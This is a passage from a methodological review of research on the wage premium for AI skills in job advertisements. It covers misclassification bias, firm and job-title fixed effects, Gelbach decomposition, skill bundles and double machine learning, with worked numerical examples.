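Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, argues that the midpoints of advertised pay ranges greatly exaggerate the AI premium. Xiang uses 6.9 million advertisements posted between 2016 and 2025 by companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges and their affiliates. Only 820,807 advertisements (12%) state pay. After controlling for education, experience, industry, city and year, the midpoint is 43 log points higher in advertisements that mention AI. Xiang reports this as 43%, but 43 log points is equivalent to 54%.

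AI advertisements also have wider pay ranges, spanning 11,676 yuan a month on average, compared with 5,750 for other advertisements. Xiang sorted the advertisements into ten bands by the width of their pay range in yuan and added a fixed effect for each band, so the regression compared only advertisements with similarly wide ranges. The premium fell to 1.1%. Xiang concludes that the original estimate is an upper bound, inflated by employers who are unsure how much to pay scarce talent, but does not conclude that AI skills are worthless.

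This test is flawed because the width of a pay range in yuan rises with pay. If every employer advertised a range from 20% below the midpoint to 20% above it, a job with a midpoint of 10,000 yuan would have a range of 8,000 to 12,000, which is 4,000 wide, and a job with a midpoint of 20,000 yuan would have a range 8,000 wide. Two advertisements would have the same width only if they offered the same pay, so a regression that holds width fixed would find no premium for AI skills or any other characteristic.

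Xiang's other results suggest that pay ranges in AI advertisements are much wider in yuan mostly because the pay is higher. If wide ranges inflated the midpoint, the premium should shrink when the regression uses only the bottom of each range. The premium is 41 log points at the bottom, almost as large as at the midpoint, and 45 at the top. This difference of 4 log points means that, after the same controls, the ratio of maximum to minimum pay is only about 4% higher in AI advertisements.

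The control also nearly eliminates the premiums for other skills. Programming falls from 30 log points to 2, and data engineering from 29 to 2. When Xiang instead splits the sample into four groups by width, the AI premium within each group is between 11 and 16 log points. More of the premium remains, as expected, because four groups leave more variation in pay than ten do. The 1.1% is therefore not a credible estimate of what employers offer for AI skills. A fairer control would be the ratio of maximum to minimum pay, which does not rise automatically with salary.

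Xiang's preferred cautious range of 18 to 23 log points comes from dropping the highest and lowest 15% or 20% of salaries. If AI jobs are more common among the highest salaries, this removes many of the advertisements that create the gap. The 43 log point estimate doesn't isolate the value of the skill either, because the regression has no firm fixed effects.

The paper also has inconsistent figures. Two tables put the share of advertisements with any digital skill at 79.8%, while the text implies 21% in 2016 and 26% in 2025. The 79.8% figure cannot be right, because the shares for the five digital categories add up to 41.8%, which is the most the combined share could be. The AI premium for the full sample is 23 or 26 log points in some tables and 43 or 44 in others, although the controls appear to be the same.

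### Which advertisements ask for AI skills

Most studies classify advertisements with a list of skills or keywords. In *By Degree(s)*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) used a list of 349 skills. They took 294 from Lightcast's categories for machine learning and language processing and added 55 by hand, including Apache Spark, a data-processing engine that many people use without doing any machine learning. By this measure, 1.7% of American advertisements asked for an AI skill in 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) gives 5.4% for April 2026, but counts any advertisement with AI-related terms. The two figures differ partly because the share grew and partly because the definitions are different.

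Simple text searches match unintended words. Xiang's list includes "CV" for computer vision, and the program looks for those letters anywhere in the text, so an advertisement that asks applicants to email a CV could count as an AI job. The list of programming terms includes the language Go, whose letters also appear in "Google" and "category". Xiang does screen out phrases such as "no machine learning experience required".

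A correct match can still mislead when the term does not describe the work. Lightcast's principal economist, Elizabeth Crofoot, told Human Resources Director that many employers "sprinkle" artificial intelligence into advertisements to attract applicants. Others mention it in a standard paragraph about the company. The Ontario law that requires pay ranges also requires employers to disclose whether they use AI in hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the sectors with the largest increases in AI mentions in Ontario also had some of the largest increases in stated pay. A text search could therefore add a receptionist's job to the AI group because the employer uses AI to screen applications, at the same time as the advertisement starts to show the salary.

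*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) splits each job advertisement into sentences. One language model discards sentences that do not describe a skill, such as those about the company or its benefits. Another compares each remaining sentence with 13,939 skills in a European catalogue and assigns it up to five that are close enough in meaning. Matching by meaning also catches skills that employers only imply. A keyword search, by contrast, finds three skills in "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" but only one in "proficiency in relevant software for data analysis", although the two jobs may be identical.

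Researchers also have to decide whether to separate AI developer skills from AI user skills. Koll and colleagues find premiums of about 9% for developer skills and 4% for user skills, so a combined estimate depends on the mix of the two. They began with skills that were almost absent from advertisements in 2010 and 2011 and used ChatGPT to sort them into developer, user and non-AI skills. This method excludes AI skills that employers already requested in 2010, so advertisements that list only those skills go into the comparison group.

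### Employers write different skill lists for similar jobs

The skills listed in a job advertisement depend on the employer as well as the job. Chen and colleagues studied 14 million advertisements by Chinese listed firms from 2018 to 2022 and measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patents. As this stock grew, the firm listed more skills, both standard and nonstandard for the occupation. An increase of 150 patents was associated with about 3% more skills. Firms with more AI patents also used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with" and described the same job more consistently across advertisements.

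The increase in skills is less certain than the change in wording. Chen and colleagues add up the skills in all of a firm's advertisements for an occupation each year, so a firm can raise its total just by advertising more often. But if the finding is right, it makes the AI premium harder to interpret. A technically advanced company may write "PyTorch", a machine learning tool, where another writes "relevant software", and only the first advertisement enters the AI group. If the first company also pays better in general, its higher pay looks like a return to the skill. Firm fixed effects remove lasting differences in how companies write advertisements, but they don't remove changes within a company as it builds AI expertise, and Chen and colleagues found their effect within firms over time.

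Repeated advertisements also distort the data by giving more weight to jobs that employers advertise often. Lightcast looks for copies within 60 days, so a vacancy that an employer reposts every three months counts four times a year. Xiang keeps one advertisement per company, job title, city and year, which merges separate vacancies even if their pay or skills differ.

Employers may also ask for skills that the job does not need. In *Skill demand versus skill use*, Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025) checked this with 2,750 new hires in Denmark between 2007 and 2017. They matched each worker to advertisements that the worker's firm had posted for the same occupation in the month the worker started or the four months before. The workers had described their main tasks in their own words in a national survey. Daly and colleagues sorted these descriptions and the advertisements into the same nine skill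 categories.

When a worker named a main skill, the advertisement also asked for it in 89% of cases on average. That figure is high partly because some categories appear in nearly every advertisement. Social skills matched 92% of the time, but 90% of all advertisements asked for them. Specific computer skills, the category closest to AI, provide a better test. Of the workers who mainly used these skills, 68% had a matching advertisement, compared with 39% of the whole sample. The advertisements are clearly informative about these skills, but they missed almost a third of the workers who mainly used them.

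The match is weak in the other direction. When an advertisement listed a skill, only 14% of the workers on average named it as a main skill. The rest may still have used it. Advertisements listed skills in six categories on average, while most workers who named any skill named only one category. Daly and colleagues conclude that advertisements record whether a job uses a skill at all, while the survey records whether the skill is central.

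In jobs that advertised for cognitive skills, people who mainly used those skills earned substantially more than those who did not. The same is probably true of jobs that advertised for AI skills, although the Danish data have no category for AI. A single yes-or-no variable for AI skills hides this difference.

### How misclassification shrinks the premium

When mistakes in classification have nothing to do with pay, they pull the estimate towards zero:

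measured gap = true gap × (share of the AI group that really needs AI − share of the other group that really needs AI)

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 200 of 10,000 advertisements really require AI skills and offer 30 log points more than the rest. Three skill lists classify the 10,000 advertisements, each with different errors.

| Skill list | AI jobs found, out of 200 | Other jobs wrongly included, out of 9,800 | Share of the AI group that is correct | Measured gap |
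|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 10 | 91% | 27 log points |
| Medium | 160 | 98 | 62% | 18 log points |
| Broad | 190 | 392 | 33% | 10 log points |

For the medium list, 160 of the 258 advertisements in the AI group are for AI jobs, as are 40 of the 9,742 in the other group, which the list missed. The measured gap is therefore 0.30 × (0.620 − 0.004) = 0.185. The narrow list misses half of all AI jobs but gives the best estimate, because 100 missed jobs barely change the average of a group of almost 10,000. As long as AI jobs are rare, wrongly including ordinary jobs distorts the estimate far more than missing AI jobs does.

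The bias can also be upward if the mistakes are related to pay. Suppose the 98 wrongly included advertisements in the medium list come from technology companies that praise their own AI in every advertisement and pay 40 log points above the market. The measured gap is then 34 log points, above the true gap. A broader list can therefore lower or raise the measured gap, depending on whose advertisements it adds.

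### Checks before the first regression

A researcher can find most of these problems with simple counts and averages:

1. Count the advertisements that remain after each step. Koll and colleagues started with 77.7 million that stated pay and kept 53.4 million with complete information. Their most detailed comparison used about 46 million, because the others had no comparable advertisement. If AI jobs drop out faster than other jobs, the estimate describes an unusual set of AI jobs.
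2. Compare the share of AI and other advertisements that state pay, by year, state, occupation and size of firm. Mark the dates of transparency laws before interpreting any trend.
3. Calculate the raw pay gap at the minimum, midpoint and maximum, and again for advertisements with a single figure. Compare the ratio of maximum to minimum pay in the two groups as well as the width in money.
4. Read the advertisements with the highest and lowest salaries. A monthly salary recorded as an annual one usually turns up here. Separate base pay from total pay where the data allow it.
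5. Find the ten terms that put the most advertisements into the AI group and read a sample for each. An error like "CV" is obvious within minutes.
6. Have two people classify a random sample from each group without seeing the pay. Their results give the two shares in the formula above. The sample from the non-AI group has to be large, since only about one in 250 may be a missed AI job.
7. Keep one advertisement per employer, title, place and quarter, and see whether the raw gap changes.
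8. Check that the totals are possible. The share of advertisements with any digital skill cannot exceed the sum of the separate digital categories.

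## Comparing jobs within the same firm and job title

After cleaning the data, a researcher can compare job advertisements that ask for AI skills with increasingly similar ones that don't, and see how much the pay gap falls at each step. Each step rules out some explanations for the gap but leaves fewer advertisements to compare. The narrowest comparisons can also remove extra pay that employers offer for AI skills.

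### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanations it removes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI advertisements with all others | None | All of them |
| Same occupation, place and year | Better-paid kinds of work, expensive cities, general pay growth | Better-paying firms, different jobs within an occupation, seniority, hiring standards |
| Same firm as well | The firm effect, including conditions and hiring standards common to all its jobs | Different jobs within the firm, seniority, higher standards for particular jobs |
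| Same job title as well | Most differences in the kind of work and some in seniority | Seniority within a title, differences between teams, higher standards for particular jobs |
| Same firm, occupation and county in one year | Local pay for the occupation and changes in the firm's general pay | Different titles within the occupation, seniority, teams, higher standards for particular jobs |

Job titles matter because even detailed occupations mix very different jobs. *Habilidades en inteligencia artificial y prima salarial en los mercados laborales locales* (García Lázaro, 2025) shows this with British job advertisements from 2020 to 2023. The occupation "programmers and software developers" includes both computer vision engineers and computer repair technicians. Nearly all advertisements for computer vision engineers ask for AI skills, five on average, but only 1.3% of those for computer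 repair technicians ask for any. A regression that controls for occupation but not job title treats the two as the same kind of work, so the difference in their pay adds to the estimated AI premium.

### From broad to narrow comparisons

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, 2020), an early large study, found a large premium for AI skills in online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. According to *Pay and Beyond*, the version published in 2021 also found premiums within the same firm and within the same job title.

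Azar and colleagues also found that firms with a high share of AI advertisements offered more pay for their other jobs. This is direct evidence of a firm effect, because AI skills cannot explain why such a firm offers a high salary for an accounting job that doesn't require them. The firms that asked for AI skills most often also had higher market values, more cash and more research and development spending, so they could probably afford to pay everyone well. Some may pay more because AI has made the whole company more productive, and others because they want better accountants. A firm fixed effect removes the extra pay in all these cases.

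Koll and colleagues show how much the premium shrinks as the comparison narrows. Their main results are for all "new skills", which were almost absent from American job advertisements in 2010 and 2011. These include AI skills but also others, such as TikTok. Every comparison in the table also controls for the number of skills listed and whether the advertisement states hourly, monthly or annual pay.

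| What the regression holds fixed | Premium for any new skill | Advertisements left |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, industry and county, each by year | 6.3 log points | 53.4 million |
| The same, plus firm | 4.2 log points | 53.1 million |
| The same, plus firm by year | 4.3 log points | 52.4 million |
| Each combination of occupation, industry, county and year | 3.4 log points | 46.6 million |
| The same combinations, plus firm | 2.4 log points | 46.3 million |
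| The same combinations, plus firm by year | 2.3 log points | 45.8 million |

Adding firm fixed effects to the broadest comparison lowers the premium by a third, because high-paying firms ask for new skills more often. Giving each firm a separate intercept for every year barely changes it further, so the premium does not come from firms that raised everyone's pay when they began to ask for new skills.

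For AI skills, Koll and colleagues report results from the third and last rows. The premium for AI developer skills falls from 8.8 log points to 5.7 (about 9% to 6%), and the premium for AI user skills falls from 4.0 log points to 1.4. Most of the user premium therefore comes from differences between detailed local job markets, such as between marketing managers at software companies in San Francisco and those at retailers in Ohio.

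Even in the last row, the regression adds one intercept for the firm to another for the local job market, so it does not compare only advertisements from the same firm for the same occupation in the same county. Suppose a bank pays its staff 10% above the local rate on average, but its software developers 25% above. The two intercepts account for the bank's higher average pay and for what developers earn locally, but not for the extra 15% that this bank pays developers. If most of the bank's AI advertisements are for developers, some of that 15% will count as a return to AI skills. A single intercept for each combination of firm, occupation, county and year would solve the problem, but many combinations would contain only one advertisement.

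Recruitment agencies complicate the comparison because they post advertisements for many employers. Holding the "firm" fixed then holds the agency fixed, while the employers who set the pay vary. When Koll and colleagues excluded agencies, the new-skill premium fell but did not disappear. It also fell, from 2.3 log points to about 1.4 in the strictest comparison, when they used only advertisements that state a single pay figure instead of a range. Employers that state a single figure may have more standardised pay, or using the midpoints of wide ranges may inflate the main estimate.

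### Which advertisements determine the estimate

The number of advertisements left in a regression exaggerates how many of them say anything about AI pay. If all of a firm's advertisements ask for AI skills, or none do, the firm offers no comparison. In a regression with firm fixed effects and no other controls, the premium is a weighted average of the gaps inside each firm:

weight of a firm = n × s × (1 − s)

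Here n is the firm's number of advertisements and s is the share that list AI skills. Suppose two firms each post 1,000 advertisements. The first, with 500 for AI jobs, has a weight of 250, and the second, with 20, has a weight of 19.6. If the first pays 2% more for AI jobs and the second 20% more, the estimated premium is 3.3%. A within-firm premium therefore mostly reflects pay at employers that recruit heavily for both AI and other jobs, and may be a poor guide to what a hospital or a retailer pays its first machine learning specialist.

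The same applies to job titles. García Lázaro counts 7,347 British advertisements for Python developers, of which 98.8% ask for an AI skill by her definition. A comparison within this title would set the more than 7,000 advertisements that ask for an AI skill against the 86 that don't.

### Why the order of the controls matters

How much of the premium firms appear to explain depends on which controls the regression already includes. In one comparison, adding firm fixed effects reduces the premium from 6.3 log points to 4.2, a drop of 2.1. When the regression already holds fixed each combination of occupation, industry, county and year, adding them reduces the premium by only about 1 log point. High-paying firms are concentrated in particular industries and places, so the two sets of controls partly explain the same wage differences, and the regressions attribute that overlap to whichever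 set is added first.

Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, sets out the method that Portugal and colleagues used to avoid this problem. An invented example shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that 70% of AI advertisements come from high-paying firms, compared with 30% of other advertisements, and that the same percentages have well-paid job titles. In a regression that includes everything, AI skills add 8 log points to pay, a high-paying firm adds 20 and a well-paid title adds 30. The raw gap is then:

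8 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 20 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 30 = 28 log points

Now suppose that, in both the AI group and the other group, advertisements from high-paying firms are 50 percentage points more likely to have a well-paid title than those of other firms. A regression that controls for only the firm or only the title then picks up part of the effect of the other.

| Method | Premium at each stage, in log points | Credited to firms | Credited to job titles |
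|---|---|---|---|
| Add firms, then titles | 28 → 14 → 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Add titles, then firms | 28 → 12 → 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Gelbach's decomposition | 28 → 8 | 8 | 12 |

The final premium is 8 log points in every case, but the amount credited to firms ranges from 4 to 14 log points. Gelbach's method multiplies each variable's effect in the full regression by the difference in that variable between AI and other advertisements, as in the equation above. The contributions add up to the total fall in the premium.

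With thousands of firms, the researcher estimates the full regression, attaches the estimated firm effect to each advertisement, and compares the average firm effect for AI advertisements with the average for the rest. If the shortest regression includes controls, such as year, the comparison must also adjust for them. The shortest and full regressions must use the same advertisements. Otherwise, part of the fall in the premium may come from dropping advertisements that have no match.

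The decomposition's results don't depend on the order in which controls are added, but the contributions it estimates aren't necessarily causal effects. If a firm gives someone a better title because the job needs machine learning, the method still attributes the extra pay to the title.

### Why British estimates differ

The Oxford estimate of 23 log points comes from a fairly broad comparison, with no fixed effects for firms or job titles. Bone and colleagues controlled for education, but they could account only for requirements that employers stated. About a third of AI advertisements and 12% of other advertisements mention a formal qualification. An employer who assumes every applicant will have a degree, and doesn't say so, looks the same in the data as one who would hire a school leaver. This may be why controlling for education lowers the premium by only 3 log points.

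Bone and colleagues tested their scarcity explanation by estimating the premium separately for 26 occupations in each year. The premium was higher in occupations where a larger share of advertisements asked for AI skills. But it was no higher where that share had grown most over the previous two years, where we would expect the worst shortages. Another explanation is that occupations with many AI advertisements contain more specialised, well-paid jobs, which a regression without job titles cannot separate from other jobs in the same occupation.

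García Lázaro used British job advertisements from the same supplier, Lightcast, but found much smaller premiums. She defined a local labour market as one job title in one commuting area, such as data analysts in Leeds, and limited the analysis to 545 titles in professional occupations. The regression relates pay in each market and year to the share of advertisements that ask for an AI skill, so the premium is the predicted pay difference between a market where no advertisements ask for one and a market where all do.

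| Period | Controlling for year and area | Controlling for job title as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | 10.4 log points | 3.7 log points |
| 2012–2019 | 5.5 log points | 0.7 log points |
| 2020–2023 | 18.1 log points | 8.6 log points |

Without job titles in the regression, the estimate for 2020 to 2023 is not far below the Oxford one. Adding them cuts the estimate by more than half. The Oxford figure is therefore probably so much higher mainly because it does not control for job title.

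Other differences between the two studies matter. García Lázaro dropped the highest-paid 2% of advertisements, which probably included a disproportionate number of AI jobs. She also compared professionals only with other professionals. Her list of 247 AI skills seems to cover ordinary programming, since 97% of advertisements for JavaScript developers count as asking for AI skills. Including so many ordinary jobs in the AI group would normally shrink the premium.

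The estimate of 0.7 log points for 2012 to 2019 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and García Lázaro concludes that there was no premium before 2020. But the same regression also includes the average number of AI skills in the advertisements that ask for any. Each additional AI skill was associated with 1.3% higher pay in those years, so employers seem to have paid more for jobs that required several.

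Her figures may also still include a firm effect. If a well-paying bank opens an office in Leeds and advertises for data analysts with AI skills, it raises both the average pay of analysts in Leeds and the share of advertisements there that ask for AI skills. Controlling for job title and area separately does not remove this effect.

Other studies that compare similar jobs also find premiums below 10% for AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* reports British premiums of 5.8% for digital skills within the same role and around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills, citing *The Digital Skill Premium* (Garcia-Lazaro, Mendez-Astudillo and colleagues, 2025). *Skills That Pay* (Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) compared advertisements with the same job title in Asia and the Pacific and found that advanced digital skills raised pay by about 26%. Indeed Hiring Lab gives the same figure and estimates that AI skills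 add another 3.6% to 6%. A comparison that ignores other digital skills could easily count some of the 26% as a return to AI skills.

### When the comparison is too narrow

A smaller estimate from a stricter comparison is not always more accurate. Suppose a company advertises 100 data scientist jobs that all require machine learning, and pays £66,000 instead of £60,000 because of that requirement. Sixty of the advertisements mention machine learning, and forty omit it because the company assumes applicants will know it. Comparing the two groups gives a premium of zero, although the company is paying 10% extra for the skill. Forty such omissions barely affect an estimate for the whole market, but within one firm and title they may account for all the variation in the data.

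Employers may also change the title when they add the skill. If a software engineer's job becomes a higher-paid "machine learning engineer" job, a comparison within titles sets it against other machine learning engineers and misses the increase. Koll and colleagues looked at titles that had emerged since 2011 and found some evidence that part of the pay for new skills appears in jobs with new titles. In their strictest comparison, a new title without new skills went with slightly lower pay, a new skill under an old title added about 2.2%, and a new skill with a new title added about 3.6%.

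### Firm size and benefits

*Pay and Beyond* compares the AI premium at large and small firms using regressions that do not control for firm or occupation, so the bigger rise at small and medium-sized firms is hard to interpret. The typical vacancy at a small company may be for a receptionist or a driver, while a large technology company also advertises for many well-paid engineers without AI skills. The same AI salary would then produce a bigger premium at the small company. *Pay and Beyond* acknowledges that the jobs being compared may explain part of the difference.

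The measure of firm size is also rough. *Pay and Beyond* uses a random sample of ten million advertisements and classifies firms by how many they had in it in 2018, with a threshold of six. It treats companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as a separate group. A company founded after 2018 would presumably count as small, even if it is an AI start-up with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. The share of AI advertisements at small firms roughly tripled to 3% by the end of 2025, so the recent premium may come from quite different firms than the earlier one.

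The same study searched the advertisements for six benefits. After controlling for industry, state, year, education, experience and pay, AI advertisements were more likely to offer remote work and parental leave and to describe an inclusive culture. They were no more likely to offer tuition assistance or paid leave. Controlling for occupation noticeably reduced the difference in remote work but did not eliminate it. A regression with firm fixed effects produced no result because most firms had too few AI advertisements that mentioned benefits. *Pay and Beyond* instead compared AI and other advertisements within firms and within occupations, and found that the AI advertisements mentioned benefits more often.

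The evidence suggests that AI jobs are more likely than comparable jobs to offer remote work and parental leave, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they paid more to make up for bad conditions. *Pay and Beyond* cites an estimate by Cullen and colleagues that American technology workers would accept 25% less pay for remote or hybrid work. If 30% of AI jobs and 10% of comparable jobs offered it, the difference would be worth about 5% of pay on average (0.20 × 25%), in addition to the wage premium. After 2022, the wage premium was smaller in AI advertisements that offered remote work, as we would expect if workers give up some pay for it.

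But employers advertise the attractive parts of a job and leave out the late nights, uncertain funding and new tools to learn every year. In a Danish survey by Humlum and colleagues, also cited in *Pay and Beyond*, workers at higher-paying firms reported better perks and more flexibility, but also more stress, a faster pace and a higher risk of layoffs. Overall, their conditions were slightly worse. The benefits in AI advertisements are therefore good evidence that the wage premium doesn't compensate workers for inflexible work or poor parental leave, but it could still compensate them for stress, insecurity or constant retraining.

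Firm fixed effects account for the many conditions that apply to a whole company. If everyone at a firm gets the same parental leave and faces the same risk of layoffs, neither can explain why the firm pays more for its AI jobs. Conditions specific to those jobs, such as the need to retrain, could still explain a gap within the firm.

### What can differ between two advertisements with the same employer and title

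A "data scientist" may be a recent graduate or the supervisor of a team. Koll and colleagues did not control for job title, required education or required experience, so their estimates may partly reflect seniority. In their strictest comparison, advertisements with one new skill offered 1.6% more pay and those with four or more offered 6.0% more. Employers may be paying for each additional skill, or more senior jobs may list more new skills. The problem is probably worst for managers, whose level of responsibility is often hard to judge from their titles. Azar and colleagues found the highest AI premium in managerial occupations, and Koll and colleagues found the highest new-skill premium there too. Controlling for years of experience and for words such as "senior" or "lead" helps, but only when the advertisement includes them.

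Pay also varies between teams. A bank may employ some software engineers to build trading systems and others to maintain the website for its branches. Their titles, employer and city are the same, but the trading team probably pays more and is more likely to need machine learning. Some advertisements name the department, so a researcher could compare jobs within it.

The employer's hiring standard is harder to control for because it can differ between two advertisements with the same firm, title and place. Fixed effects for these cannot remove that difference, and narrowing the comparison can make it a larger share of the remaining wage gap. In the earlier invented example, higher standards account for 8 of the 30 log points in the raw gap, and for 8 of the 13 that remain after controlling for the firm, other skills and seniority.

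## Separating AI skills from the other skills in the same advertisement

Two advertisements for data scientists at the same bank can ask for different skills. If one mentions machine learning, it probably also asks for the programming language Python, and perhaps for statistics and cloud computing. The bank offers one salary for the whole set. To work out how much of that salary pays for machine learning, a researcher needs advertisements that ask for the other skills without machine learning, and these are often rare.

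### How pay for Python can look like pay for AI

In the following invented example, employers ask for AI skills, Python, both or neither.

| Skills in the advertisement | Log hourly pay | Hourly pay | Share of AI advertisements | Share of other advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.40 | £30.00 | – | 90% |
| Python only | 3.60 | £36.60 | – | 10% |
| AI only | 3.45 | £31.50 | 10% | – |
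| AI and Python | 3.66 | £38.90 | 90% | – |

The average for each group depends on how many of its advertisements ask for Python:

AI advertisements: 0.9 × 3.66 + 0.1 × 3.45 = 3.639

other advertisements: 0.1 × 3.60 + 0.9 × 3.40 = 3.420

The raw gap in log pay between advertisements that require AI skills and those that don't is 0.219, or about 24%. But an AI requirement adds only 0.05 in jobs without Python and 0.06 in jobs with it. Most of the gap comes from Python, which adds 0.20 to log pay and is 80 percentage points more common in AI advertisements (0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16). Firm fixed effects would not reduce the gap if every firm's advertisements followed the same pattern.

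The same confusion can arise with people. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* raises the possibility that proficiency in AI is simply a sign that someone has many skills.

### Why one skill need not have one price

In the example, an AI requirement is worth almost the same with and without Python. Many studies make the broader assumption that a skill has the same return everywhere. *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings* (Heckman and Scheinkman, 1987) questions this assumption with a model in which pay is the sum of a worker's skills, each multiplied by a price.

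If workers could sell their skills separately, each skill would have the same price in every sector. If banks paid more for mathematics than hospitals did, people would sell their mathematics to banks and their patience to hospitals until each skill's price was the same in both. But an employer has to hire the whole person. A nurse who moves to a bank because it pays well for mathematics brings her patience too, and the bank may have little use for it.

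Heckman (2023), in *Efficiency Units, Elementary Hedonic Models (Gorman and Lancaster)*, explains when the price of a skill differs between sectors. If workers differ enough in their mix of skills, banks can hire the mathematical ones and hospitals the patient ones, and each skill still ends up with the same price in both sectors. If banks want a more mathematical workforce than the available workers can provide, mathematical skill remains relatively more expensive in banking. Workers then choose the sector that pays most for their whole bundle of skills.

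Testing whether skill prices are equal across sectors is difficult because no dataset records every skill. Heckman and Scheinkman followed the pay of the same people over time and assumed that their unrecorded skills stayed constant. In the simplest version, with one hidden skill, first-period pay stands in for that skill in an equation for second-period pay. First-period pay also includes luck, so the method uses only the part of it that third-period pay can predict, because the hidden skill affects both periods but the luck does not. Using American data, they rejected equal prices across sectors.

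A national AI premium may therefore average several prices. The model also adds up the value of skills in pounds, not percentages. A skill worth £3 an hour raises pay by 10% in a job that would otherwise pay £30 an hour and by 7.5% in one that would pay £40, so its percentage premium depends on the other skills the employer pays for.

### Counts, interactions and whole bundles

The simplest adjustment is to control for the number of skills in the advertisement, as Koll and colleagues do. This accounts for the longer skill lists in AI advertisements, but it gives every skill the same weight, including skills as different as punctuality and Python.

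The count can also absorb part of the AI premium if it includes the AI skill itself. Suppose an AI skill adds b to log pay and every other skill adds c. In terms of the total number of skills, the equation becomes:

log pay = constant + (b − c) × AI + c × total number of skills

If the regression controls for the total number of skills in the advertisement, including AI skills, the coefficient on AI is b − c, the value of an AI skill minus the value of an ordinary one. If the AI skill is worth 0.05 and other skills are worth 0.02 each, the coefficient is 0.03. If the control counts only the non-AI skills, the coefficient is 0.05.

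A better method gives each important skill its own variable and adds an interaction term, which equals 1 only when an advertisement asks for both skills. For the Python example, the equation is:

log pay = 3.40 + 0.05 × AI + 0.20 × Python + 0.01 × (AI × Python)

The interaction of 0.01 means that the two skills together raise pay by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, so economists call them complements. If the interaction were negative, the combined effect would be less than the sum.

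Researchers can also treat each combination of skills as a separate category and compare pay between combinations. With two skills, this gives the same information as the interaction, but researchers must specify which combinations to compare. A Python programmer considering whether to learn machine learning should compare 3.66 with 3.60, while a beginner who would have to learn both should compare 3.66 with 3.40.

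The number of bundles soon becomes unmanageable, because ten skills make 1,024 bundles and fifteen make 32,768. Most will be empty or contain only AI advertisements. Those AI advertisements have no comparable advertisement without AI, so the estimate lacks what economists call *common support*.

Even the two-skill example comes close to this problem. If 200 of 10,000 advertisements ask for AI skills, only 20 ask for them without Python, and those 20 may all come from different firms and job titles. If every AI advertisement asked for Python, the data would show only what AI adds for Python users, but a regression without an interaction term would still produce one premium and apply it to everyone. If no other advertisement asked for Python either, the data would show a gap of 0.26 for the pair but not how to divide it between the two skills. A table counting the advertisements with each combination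 of skills shows which comparisons the data can support.

Some control variables measure the AI skill itself. Suppose a researcher defines AI advertisements by the phrase "machine learning" and controls for PyTorch, a machine learning tool. The regression then compares advertisements that list PyTorch and include the phrase with advertisements that list PyTorch but don't include the phrase. Employers want a machine learning specialist in both cases, so the estimated premium may be close to zero even if they pay well for machine learning.

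### Double machine learning, step by step

Skill lists miss much of the information in an advertisement. In *Skill requirements in job advertisements*, Ao, Horvath and colleagues (2022) compared ways of extracting skills from more than a million British advertisements. Skill lists written by experts explained about 20% of the variation in pay. They also used a computer program to group words that tend to appear together into topics, and these topics explained about 45%. Ao and colleagues infer that the topics identify skills better, but a topic can also predict pay because it contains words like "director", which indicate seniority rather than skill.

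The full text of an advertisement has far too many words and combinations of words for an ordinary regression. Double machine learning uses prediction algorithms to adjust for them. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain the general method, which works as follows for AI skills:

1. Remove the salary and all AI terms from the text. Divide the advertisements into, say, five parts, keeping all of an employer's advertisements in the same part.
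2. Train an algorithm on four parts to predict log pay from the remaining text, then use it to predict pay in the fifth. Repeat until every advertisement has a prediction. Subtract this from actual log pay to get the pay residual.
3. In the same way, predict the probability that each advertisement asks for AI skills. Subtract this from 1 if it does ask for them and from 0 if it does not, to get the AI residual.
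4. Regress the pay residual on the AI residual. The slope is the estimated premium.

In the Python example, the only text left after step 1 is whether the advertisement mentions Python. If half of all advertisements ask for AI skills, the calculation is:

| Skills in the advertisement | Log pay | Predicted log pay | Pay residual | Predicted probability of AI | AI residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
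| Neither | 3.40 | 3.405 | −0.005 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Python only | 3.60 | 3.654 | −0.054 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| AI only | 3.45 | 3.405 | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| AI and Python | 3.66 | 3.654 | 0.006 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The slope is 0.055, midway between the true values of 0.05 and 0.06. The method removes the pay for Python even if the researcher doesn't know that Python matters.

Predicting both pay and the AI requirement makes the estimated premium less sensitive to mistakes, because an error in predicted pay biases the premium only to the extent that it is correlated with an error in the predicted AI requirement. Dividing the data into parts allows the algorithm to make predictions only for advertisements it did not train on. An algorithm can partly memorise its training advertisements, which would make its predictions for them too good and the residuals too small.

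The choice of algorithm can still change the sign of the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues applied the method to 258,352 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They estimated how the reward affects the time a task takes to fill, controlling for the text of the task description. Across twelve versions of the prediction algorithms, the estimated effect of a 1% higher reward ranged from a 3.9% shorter wait to a 2.1% longer one.

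Both extremes came from neural networks that explained less than 2% of the variation in waiting times, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The three versions that predicted best, all built from many decision trees, explained about 85% of the variation. Their estimates of how much a 1% higher reward shortened the wait ranged only from 0.04% to 0.06%. A study that uses this method to estimate the AI premium should therefore try several algorithms and report how well each predicts pay and the AI requirement in advertisements it was not trained on.

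### When the text says too little or too much

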